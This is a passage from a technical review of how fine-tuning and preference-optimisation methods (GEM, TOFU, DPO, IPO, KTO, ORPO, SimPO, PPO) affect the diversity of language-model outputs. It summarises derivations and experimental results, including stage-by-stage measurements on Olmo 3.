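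Some of GEM's advantage may come only from a difference in temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy applied to a temperature-adjusted copy of the model. The programming and chat tests sampled at a temperature of 0.6. If training reached its optimum, a GEM model sampled at that temperature would behave like a cross-entropy model sampled at about 0.86. Real fine-tuning stops well before the optimum, so the two methods do produce different models, but a fairer test would still give each method its own best temperature.

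### TOFU and SED-SFT

Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that SFT loses variety because the model forgets alternatives it learned in pretraining and neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Their loss, TOFU (for "tempered focal"), combines GEM with smaller weights on tokens the model already predicts confidently. On short instructions, the Mistral model's Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) was 45 with cross-entropy, 28 with GEM and 21 with TOFU. Its quality rating fell slightly, from 4.2 with cross-entropy to 4.1 with GEM and 4.0 with TOFU. TOFU also produced the most distinct answers on NoveltyBench, so it increased variety in content as well as wording.

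More variety can mean more mistakes. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model was trained on worked solutions, using TOFU instead of cross-entropy raised the share of school problems it solved at least once in several tries from 81.7% to 88.0%. But its average success rate per try fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, which makes it much worse for someone who asks only once.

*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) tries to encourage variety only where there is a real choice. Many tokens in a solution have just one sensible value, such as the 3 when calculating the area of a 5-by-3 rectangle. The method adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to the cross-entropy loss, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training example. The penalty discourages near-certainty, but it applies only where the model's few most likely tokens together have less than a threshold share of the probability.

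They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to learn from. After SFT alone, SED-SFT scored slightly below cross-entropy on eight mathematics tests. After reinforcement learning, it scored higher, 37.7 to 35.7 on a small Llama model and 57.2 to 56.0 on a Qwen model. GEM finished below cross-entropy on both, at 32.7 and 55.5, so its benefits do not carry over to every task. A fourth loss, DFT, gave the best scores and the least varied answers before reinforcement learning. It then improved little on the Qwen model and finished below cross-entropy on both models.

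SED-SFT's lead over cross-entropy depends on its settings. Of the six that Chen and colleagues tried on the Llama model, two did worse than cross-entropy and two did about the same.

### Choosing more varied examples

Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and choose better examples, for example by including several answers to each prompt. Yuan and co-authors (2023) improved mathematical reasoning by adding distinct correct solutions to each problem, although this also gave the model more data. Ju and co-authors (2025) kept the number of examples fixed by covering fewer problems with more solutions each, and the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning.

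In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same number of puzzle solutions from either one teacher or twelve, then applied the same reinforcement learning. With twelve teachers, pass@64 on new puzzles was about 18 points higher. Increasing the kinds of puzzle from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points. In another run, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using twelve teachers raised single-try accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 34% to 65%.

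A group of twelve teachers may include better teachers, so the number of teachers is only a rough test of variety. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected solutions from a single pool. A program labelled the steps in each correct solution and recorded how often they occurred, where, and in what order. It used these records to pick two sets of the same size, one with solutions as different as possible and one with similar solutions.

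After the same reinforcement learning, an Olmo 3 model trained on the diverse set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 than the comparison model on kinds of puzzle absent from its SFT data. It solved 1,133 problems that the comparison model missed, and missed 53 that the comparison model solved. Training on the diverse set still gave scores 3.4 to 6.2 points higher across ten mathematics tests when a single Qwen model had written every candidate solution. This suggests that even one teacher's answers can vary enough for the choice among them to affect results.

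The similar set was deliberately narrow, so comparing against it exaggerates the benefit for a developer who would otherwise choose at random. On three public datasets, the method improved the average score by a relative 1.2% to 10.8% over random selection and several other selection methods. It takes only about three hours on ordinary processors to sort through 2.1 million solutions.

One explanation for the gain is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If a model solves a problem half the time, a set of eight attempts almost always includes both successes and failures. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, only 8% of such sets include both. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of test problems, compared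 with 46.9% for the model trained on similar ones. That fits the explanation, but the test had only 64 problems, so the difference is just five problems.

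## Direct preference optimisation and its relatives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps RLHF's objective but removes the reward model and reinforcement learning (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In theory, the two methods have the same target distribution, so removing reinforcement learning should not by itself prevent the loss of variety seen with RLHF. In practice, DPO can depart from that distribution in ways that make the loss worse.

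### From the reward to the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the RLHF target, in which an answer's probability is ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ beta) ÷ Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = beta × log( target(y) ÷ ref(y) ) + beta × log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But a preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

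r(a) − r(b) = beta × [ log( target(a) ÷ ref(a) ) − log( target(b) ÷ ref(b) ) ]

The reward model's loss on a pair is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the expression above for the reward difference and put the model in training, p, in place of the target:

DPO loss = −log σ( beta × [ log( p(w) ÷ ref(w) ) − log( p(l) ÷ ref(l) ) ] )

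In direct preference optimisation, the language model also serves as the reward model. Its score for an answer is beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before training. Each preference pair requires only four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the current model and under the original, and the model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

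The quantity inside σ, called the gap here, starts at 0, where the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Each training step pushes log p(w) up and log p(l) down with the same weight, beta × σ(−gap). This weight shrinks as the gap grows, so pairs the model already ranks correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

### The same target as RLHF

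Suppose 100 labellers compare two explanations of the Moon landing, and 60 prefer the one that opens with the rocket to the one that opens with the footprints. The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(gap) is 0.6, so the gap is 0.405. With beta at 0.1, the difference in log-probabilities must be ten times as large, 4.05, which multiplies the odds of the rocket opening by about 58. If the reference model assigned both openings equal probability, the trained model opens with the rocket 98% of the time, the same as under RLHF.

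In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever RLHF uses the reward model that best fits the comparisons, even if raters do not behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Dropping reinforcement learning therefore does not remove the pressure towards mode collapse. Any difference in diversity between the two methods must come from the data or from how far training departs from the theory.

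### One label per pair

Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair rather than 100. The observed share of votes for the preferred answer is therefore 100%, whatever the true split, so the loss has no minimum. It falls from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, and approaches zero as the rejected answer's probability does. Beta affects how quickly this happens but not the limit.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that RLHF has some accidental protection against overfitting. Regularisation keeps its reward model from fitting the preference labels perfectly, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. In a toy problem with three possible answers and one label for each pair, DPO gave all the probability to the answer that had won both its comparisons, however strong the KL penalty was. In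 another, it reduced the probability of an answer with no wins to zero.

A neural network is better protected than this toy model because it generalises. If thousands of similar pairs split 60/40 between two styles, the network may learn that split before it memorises individual labels. More passes over the same pairs make memorising more likely.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. RLHF and DPO in effect reward an answer by the logarithm of its odds of winning, which is infinite for an answer that always wins. IPO uses the plain probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. It needs the same pairs and reference model as DPO, and its loss is

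IPO loss = ( log( p(w) ÷ ref(w) ) − log( p(l) ÷ ref(l) ) − 1 ÷ (2 × beta) )²

A squared error does have a lowest point, so the difference in log-probabilities stops growing at 1 ÷ (2 × beta). For two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, the targets at a beta of 0.1 give the majority's answer these probabilities:

| Raters who prefer the answer | DPO and RLHF | IPO |
|---|---|---|
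| 51% | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | 98% | 73% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO should therefore keep much more variety where people disagree. However, a pair with only one label belongs in the last row, where the methods hardly differ, so the benefit depends on repeated labels or on generalisation from similar pairs. A smaller beta also removes most of the benefit. At a beta of 0.01, a 60/40 split gives the majority's answer more than 99.99% of the probability.

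That paper tests IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers and leaves language models to future work. IPO also shares a weakness with DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both losses control the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its starting point.

### When preferred answers become less likely

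The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 5. With beta at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × (−1 + 5) = 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. The preferred answer is now only 37% as likely as before, and the rejected one less than 1% as likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement. Others had already observed it and attributed it to long answers, large datasets or the limited capacity of models. Razin and colleagues reproduced it with one prompt and one-word answers. They gave three small models a statement to agree or disagree with and trained them to prefer one word to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to as low as 1%,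 and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the gains went to other spellings such as "yes".

The cause is how a model represents words. It assigns each word a vector and scores the word by how well the vector matches the model's internal state. A DPO step moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors are single numbers on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3, and that "No" is preferred to "Never". The direction is −2 − (−3) = +1, towards agreement. For each unit of movement, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, "No" falls by 2 and "Never" falls by 3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains far more. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same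 thing happens whenever two answers are so alike that what they share cancels out in the subtraction.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. If A is the sum of the model's internal states along the preferred answer, and B the sum along the rejected one, then

CHES = A·B − A·A

The researchers ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five score levels. The probability of the preferred answers rose when models trained on the lowest-scoring pairs, but fell further as the score increased. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

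In one experiment, DPO training meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. Each model generated two replies per request, and a judge model ranked refusals higher. In more than 70% of pairs, both replies were refusals, so DPO was often lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another. The refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for a Llama model and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a Gemma model. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

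*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average probability of preferred answers also falls on prompts outside the training set. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on one pair also made paraphrases of the preferred answer more likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. The paper suggests this spillover as a possible cause of displacement, since lowering the probability of a rejected answer could also lower that of a preferred answer that resembles it.

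Displacement is often harmless, since DPO generally improves instruction following. Its effect on diversity depends on where the displaced probability goes, which the DPO loss does not determine. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example with three answers. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and never produces the third, and the training data contains only one comparison, in which the first is preferred to the second. A model that gives the first answer 10%, the second 0% and the third 90% minimises the DPO loss. RLHF could never produce this model, because its target gives no probability to an answer that the reference model never produces. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that the comparisons cover all the answers, but real datasets cover very few.

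### How rejected answers disappear

The DPO loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but not to the probabilities themselves. The slope of log p is 1/p, so a small change in probability affects the loss more when the probability is low. The loss is therefore p(w) ÷ p(l) times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability, p(l), as to the preferred answer's, p(w). If the two answers in the example with log-probability falls of 1 and 5 had started out equally likely, this ratio would now be e⁴, or about 55. As the model suppresses the rejected answer, each further drop of a given size in its probability reduces the loss by more.

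An answer's probability can also fall by a larger factor than it can rise. An answer with a probability of 40% can become at most 2.5 times as likely, but it can become a million times less likely. If repeated training on a single label keeps widening the gap between a short preferred answer and the rejected one, most of the widening eventually has to come from making the rejected answer less likely.

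DPO's treatment of rejected answers matters for variety because those answers are often good. An explanation that opens with the footprints might lose by a single vote to one that opens with the rocket. SFT on the winner lowers the probability of the footprints answer only indirectly. DPO lowers it directly, and with only one label for the pair, its loss has no finite minimum at which the push would stop.

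Experiments show that such suppression can go too far, though none isolates the imbalance as the cause. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect programs from a contest dataset, and after one pass it wrote meaningless code fragments that solved no problems. The pairs came from the dataset rather than the model, so the mismatch between the two may also have contributed.

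### KTO

Pairs are expensive to collect, and most feedback in real products is a verdict on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for that kind of data. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Write s for log( p(y) ÷ ref(y) ) and z for the reference point, which is an estimate of the model's KL divergence from the reference model. The losses are

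good answer: weight × [ 1 − σ( beta × (s − z) ) ]

bad answer: weight × [ 1 − σ( beta × (z − s) ) ]

Developers can weight good and bad answers differently. The losses for both flatten out at the extremes, so an answer whose probability has already changed a lot has little further influence on training.

KTO matched or beat DPO in the paper's experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its data came from splitting DPO's pairs into single answers. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. In the same experiments, preference training in general added almost nothing to SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters, though these were the Pythia and Llama models of 2023. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, partly because KTO can handle unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

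KTO should affect diversity in two opposite ways. It can help because two good explanations can both get a thumbs-up, whereas a preference pair must mark one as worse. But it handles contested answers poorly. If a share q of users like an answer and the weights are equal, the average loss for a fixed z is q + (1 − 2q) × σ(beta × (s − z)). When q is above one half, this loss falls as the answer becomes more likely, so 51% approval pushes the model in the same direction as 99%. Splitting existing pairs into separately labelled answers also removes KTO's advantage, because an explanation that narrowly lost is then labelled "bad". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, KTO's answers were less varied in meaning than those of the SFT model it started from.

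### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a flaw in SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model only on the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, the rejected answers became likelier too, because the two were similar in style. ORPO adds a penalty for this:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on the preferred answer − lambda × log σ( log( odds(w) ÷ odds(l) ) )

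Here odds(y) is P ÷ (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty is 0.51 before weighting. Hong and colleagues set lambda between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models, so the weighted penalty is small compared with the SFT loss, which is 0.69 per token in this example. ORPO needs preference pairs but no reference model, which saves memory.

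"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" reports strong results on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an OpenAI model. Against text-davinci-003, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 48% of comparisons after SFT, 51% after SFT and DPO, and 72% after ORPO. The DPO baselines may have been weak, since the researchers could not evaluate the outputs of a Llama 2 model they had trained with SFT and DPO.

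ORPO should behave much like SFT. Its SFT term counters likelihood displacement by keeping up the probability of the preferred answer, and it does not multiply small reward differences by 1/beta. But it has no KL penalty to preserve alternatives missing from the data. Consistent with this, ORPO was the only preference method tested in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* that did not reduce variety in meaning below the SFT model's.

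### SimPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also does without a reference model. DPO scores an answer by how much likelier it has become, so it can rank the preferred answer higher while the model remains more likely to write the rejected one. SimPO instead scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes as matching the training reward to the likelihood used in generation. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts the method to mathematics, gives the loss as

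SimPO loss = −log σ( (beta ÷ length of w) × log p(w) − (beta ÷ length of l) × log p(l) − margin )

Dividing by length keeps the model from raising its score by writing longer answers, and the margin requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a minimum amount. Beta here only scales the scores and does not set the strength of a KL penalty. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the method consistently outperformed earlier ones, including DPO.

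SimPO's effect on diversity is probably mixed. Suppose a preferred answer starts at 1% and a rejected one of equal length at 50%. Under DPO, a change to 2% and 10% is already a clear success, while SimPO keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's until it is higher, which could make good but unusual answers more common. But SimPO's loss does not contain the reference model's probabilities, so only a small learning rate and early stopping preserve the original balance among answers. Measurements of diversity are scarcer for SimPO and IPO than for the other methods, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* tested neither.

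### Offline and online pairs

The original form of DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of answer pairs often written by other models. As training proceeds, the model's own answers look less like the ones in the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the online version as a loop. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, the highest and lowest become a pair, and the model takes a DPO step on that pair before writing new answers. Unlike the offline version, this requires a reward model and text generation during training, but it still avoids some of PPO's components.

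Xu and colleagues measured the benefit in 2024 with a version of DPO that collects new pairs once per round. They first trained Llama 2 7B with SFT on the safe answers in a safety dataset. Starting from that model, DPO on the dataset's fixed pairs gave safe replies 71.8% of the time, while DPO on the model's own answers reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. However, helpfulness did not improve and stayed well below PPO's.

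A compromise that needs less compute is to collect the model's own answers only once. *OffSeeker* (2026), a model for research tasks, was trained this way. The SFT version attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. Pairing the best two attempts with the worst two gave about 21,000 pairs for ordinary DPO.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that online DPO beat offline DPO for an image generator, whereas SFT worked better offline. SFT imitates its training images, so it benefited from a dataset whose images were better than the model's own. DPO compares images, so it gains more from training on the model's current mistakes. The same reasoning should apply to text, but this experiment did not test it.

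In controlled experiments for *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) traced much of the advantage of online methods to the separate preference model that labels the new pairs, so fresh answers may not be the main reason these methods do better. Zhang's offline method, DP3O, trains such a model first, then trains the language model on its estimated probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. This also deals with the problem of single labels. If the estimate is 80%, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of log 4, so beta matters again. But at a beta of 0.1, that gap still corresponds to odds of a million to one, as it does in RLHF.

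Online pairs may not preserve variety either. They do fix the problem in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, because an answer that gains too much probability soon appears in a sample and gets a score. That should bring the model closer to the RLHF target, but that target is itself narrow. A model that has already narrowed will also produce pairs of similar answers, the kind that cause displacement. The pairs that lowered two models' refusal rates came from the models themselves.

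### DPO against PPO on helpfulness

The first comparisons, now mainly of historical interest, favoured DPO. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against human summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. DPO also lost less quality at high sampling temperatures, where PPO could do no better than the base model. A user who wants varied answers can therefore raise the temperature of a DPO model with less risk of poor output.

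Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later, after tuning PPO carefully:

| Test | SFT | DPO | DPO in rounds | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward model's score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe replies | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, pass@5 | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Contest programming, best 10 of 1,000 | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

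The first two rows are for 7-billion-parameter models and the last two for 34-billion-parameter ones. In direct comparisons of dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. On the safety dataset, both forms of DPO produced a less helpful model than SFT did, while PPO produced a more helpful one.

Tuning explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. With small batches and default settings, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half the SFT model's rate. Even with tuning, PPO did no better than SFT on those problems for a 7-billion-parameter model. DPO's advantage is that it works tolerably well without so much tuning.

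*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* updated the comparison in 2025, although it used the original LLaMA 7B, which was already old. Neither method was clearly better overall. DPO and KTO were the most factually accurate on unfamiliar prompts, while PPO gave more concise answers and DPO tended to write long ones. On one set of unfamiliar harmful requests, at a temperature of 1, DPO models complied 11% of the time, PPO 18%, KTO 29% and ORPO 42%. The SFT model complied 58% of the time, but it had not been trained on safety data.

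Developers can now combine DPO with reinforcement learning. In recipes like Olmo 3's, reinforcement learning follows DPO, so it starts with whatever variety DPO has left in the model's outputs.

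## Experiments that compare the training methods side by side

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training narrows a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues note that earlier papers attributed repetitive stories to DPO, collapse in creative tasks to the reward stage, and collapse in reasoning to SFT. Theory can't settle this, because real training departs from what the objectives imply. Better evidence comes from experiments that apply several methods to the same base model and sample many answers from each trained model.

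### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT. For RLHF, they trained the SFT model further using PPO, with a beta of 0.05 and a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested best-of-16, which draws sixteen summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For instruction following, they used existing AlpacaFarm models, also built on LLaMA 7B.

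GPT-4 judged the models' answers against reference answers. In summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same on news articles, which none of the models had trained on. All three performed worse on articles than on posts by a similar amount, so RLHF wrote better news summaries than SFT but was no more robust to the change. RLHF had a clearer advantage in instruction following, where it beat both other methods and lost much less performance than SFT on unfamiliar prompts that contained several dependent steps.

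To measure diversity, the team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. RLHF's summaries of the same post were much less varied than SFT's, both in wording and in embedding distance, but the NLI measure of logical diversity showed no meaningful difference. Across summaries of different posts, RLHF was still less varied than SFT on some measures, but by a much smaller margin. OPT, an older family of models, showed the same trends at several sizes.

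Best-of-16 helps locate the cause because it uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. Across different posts, its summaries were about as varied as SFT's, or more so, in wording and meaning. The reward model alone therefore can't explain RLHF's loss of across-input diversity. The team did not report how varied best-of-16's summaries of a single post were, which would have been more informative about mode collapse. Measuring this the same way would take 256 samples per post, because each of the 16 summaries is chosen from 16 samples.

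Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty by raising its coefficient, beta, lowered both performance and per-input diversity. They had expected a stronger penalty to preserve variety by keeping the model closer to the SFT model. The result is hard to reconcile with the formula for the RLHF target, which moves back towards the SFT model as beta grows. Most likely, PPO did not reach that target, and the training process narrowed the model's outputs beyond any narrowing caused by the objective. Developers therefore can't count on a larger beta to restore variety.

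The large loss of diversity appeared only in summaries. Initial tests of the instruction-following models found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. The researchers suspect this result is due to the diversity measures, which suit short texts better than long answers. They also note that RLHF made the answers longer.

Another possible explanation is the training data. The SFT model for summarization learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while AlpacaFarm's example answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. An SFT model that imitates a single RLHF model may have little variety left for further RLHF to remove. Nobody has tested this directly, but later results are consistent with it.

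### Six methods on the same instructions

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* extends the comparison to DPO, KTO and ORPO. Janiak and co-authors started from LLaMA 7B with SFT on the AlpacaFarm data. They then applied each preference method to a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples, which the SFT model had not seen. A much larger Llama model judged factuality by whether an answer was at least as accurate as a reference answer. The safety score combines harmlessness, compliance with harmful requests and needless refusals.

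The table gives averages at a temperature of 1. Variety is the embedding distance between sixteen answers to a prompt, averaged over four test sets. Factuality and safety are each averaged over two sets of unfamiliar prompts.

| Method | Variety in meaning | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.28 | 68% | 50% |
| PPO | 0.28 | 67% | 92% |
| DPO | 0.26 | 76% | 95% |
| ORPO | 0.29 | 72% | 70% |
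| KTO | 0.24 | 76% | 79% |
| Best-of-16 | not measured separately | 73% | 60% |

KTO and DPO gave the most accurate answers, but KTO's were about 15% less varied than SFT's, and DPO's about 6% less. ORPO improved accuracy over SFT without losing variety, so higher accuracy doesn't always mean less variety. PPO's answers were slightly more varied than SFT's on two of the four test sets, and the average difference was only 1%, although the paper's text lists PPO among the methods that reduce variety.

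These differences are small compared with the effect of temperature. On familiar instructions, the SFT model's embedding distance rose from 0.07 to 0.26 when the temperature went from 0.1 to 1.0. The researchers' overall diversity score, which also includes measures of wording and logic, hardly differs between the methods. At a temperature of 1, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.49 on familiar instructions.

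The settings may also have favoured PPO. The team adjusted PPO's KL penalty to keep the trained model's divergence from the SFT model below 6, because above that level the trained model began to refuse many harmless requests. Staying this close to the SFT model gives it less opportunity to lose variety.

The small differences agree with Kirk and colleagues' result for instruction following, perhaps because both SFT models had learned from text-davinci-003's answers.

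### From the base model onwards

A comparison that begins with an SFT model can't show how much variety SFT has already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. It measures the variety of a model's next-token predictions separately from that of its complete answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this work attributes collapse in creative tasks to the reward stage.

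A model's next-token probabilities can become concentrated without its complete answers converging, and vice versa, as Gwern Branwen pointed out about text-davinci-003. If one training stage causes the first effect and another causes the second, researchers using different measures will attribute mode collapse to different stages.

On reasoning tasks, the evidence suggests that SFT causes the loss of diversity. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k fell rapidly as SFT raised pass@1, and that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored it. They attribute the drop to the model's probability converging on a single line of reasoning and final answer for each question.

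SFT also caused the largest loss in OLMo 2. *I've Seen How This Goes* sampled ten answers per prompt from each stage of the 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 1 and cut each prompt's answers to the same length.

The diversity score is based on how hard each answer is to predict from the others. On everyday instructions, it fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounted for 76% of the total drop and reinforcement learning for less than 3%. On NoveltyBench prompts, SFT accounted for 63% of the drop and DPO for 32%.

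Some of the drop at SFT may come from the chat template, which Yun and colleagues found reduces variety on its own. The base model received the prompts as bare text, while the later models received them in a template.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

The most detailed stage-by-stage evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three successive stages of Think, three of Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. This table shows changes in average embedding distance as percentages of the base model's:

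| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but they lost their variety at different stages. Think, which had learned from two teachers, lost nearly all of it during SFT. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost less at that stage, but DPO then removed 37% of what remained, compared with about 11% in Think. The researchers suggest that DPO has little effect on a model that has already lost variety, because both answers in a pair are close to what it would usually write.

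Think and Instruct ended up with similarly low output diversity. Their average embedding distances were 0.12 and 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the base model. Broader SFT data delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it.

Answers tended to lose more variety on easier tasks. After SFT, Think kept 36% of the base model's variety on school mathematics, where 92% of its answers were correct, and 54% on geometry, where half were correct. Convergence was harmful on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Think lost 79% of the base model's variety there, and for every model, the most common of sixteen answers was less accurate than the single most likely answer.

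Reinforcement learning made Think's answers slightly more varied on most tasks, especially summaries and code. The researchers think this happened because there was no KL penalty, so the model could recover answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. But on school mathematics, reinforcement learning alone cut Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, compared with an average of 5%.

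### The price of skipping SFT and DPO

RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model helpful without narrowing it, because its training seems to have added little helpfulness. The six RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, so the training improved this skill little or not at all. On IFEval, RL-Zero scored 49% and Think 79%. In story writing, RL-Zero kept about 100% of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred its stories only half the time.

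RL-Zero may therefore have kept its variety partly because training changed it so little. The RL-Zero models still had much of the ability they needed. Like all the other models, they found a correct answer at least once in sixteen tries on 94 to 97% of the school mathematics problems, but the RL-Zero models were not reliable on a single try.

The kind of reward also affected variety. The RL-Zero model trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while the one trained on code kept 88%. This may be because a strict test of whether a program runs correctly leaves fewer acceptable answers than a check on format. These are averages for a few models, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

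### Removed errors and suppressed reasoning

Removing wrong answers accounted for part of the diversity loss in Think and Instruct, from 17% on IFEval to more than 90% on one programming test. But the correct answers also became more alike. About 8.5 of the base model's sixteen answers were correct, and these were the equivalent of about 1.7 distinct answers. For Think and Instruct, the equivalent was only 1.3 to 1.6 on most of these tasks, even though about fifteen of their sixteen answers were correct on school mathematics.

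Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made Think's answers more alike. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately. The answers were generally no more varied after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, though embedding distance rose by 0.046 on stories and by 0.025 on IFEval, where Think's had fallen by 0.153.

The change made the answers much worse on hard tasks. Accuracy fell by 8% on IFEval, 18% on school mathematics, 28% on algebra, and 32% on both geometry and the HumanEval programming test. On one set of news summaries, the win rate fell by 48%.

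The experiment suggests that turning off the reasoning doesn't fix the collapse. The researchers go beyond this evidence when they conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that developers can't fix it at the time of use. Verbalized Sampling recovered much of another model's lost variety with a different prompt and no retraining. The team also measured only final answers, so Think may reach the same answer by several routes.

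### What the Olmo 3 comparison can't separate

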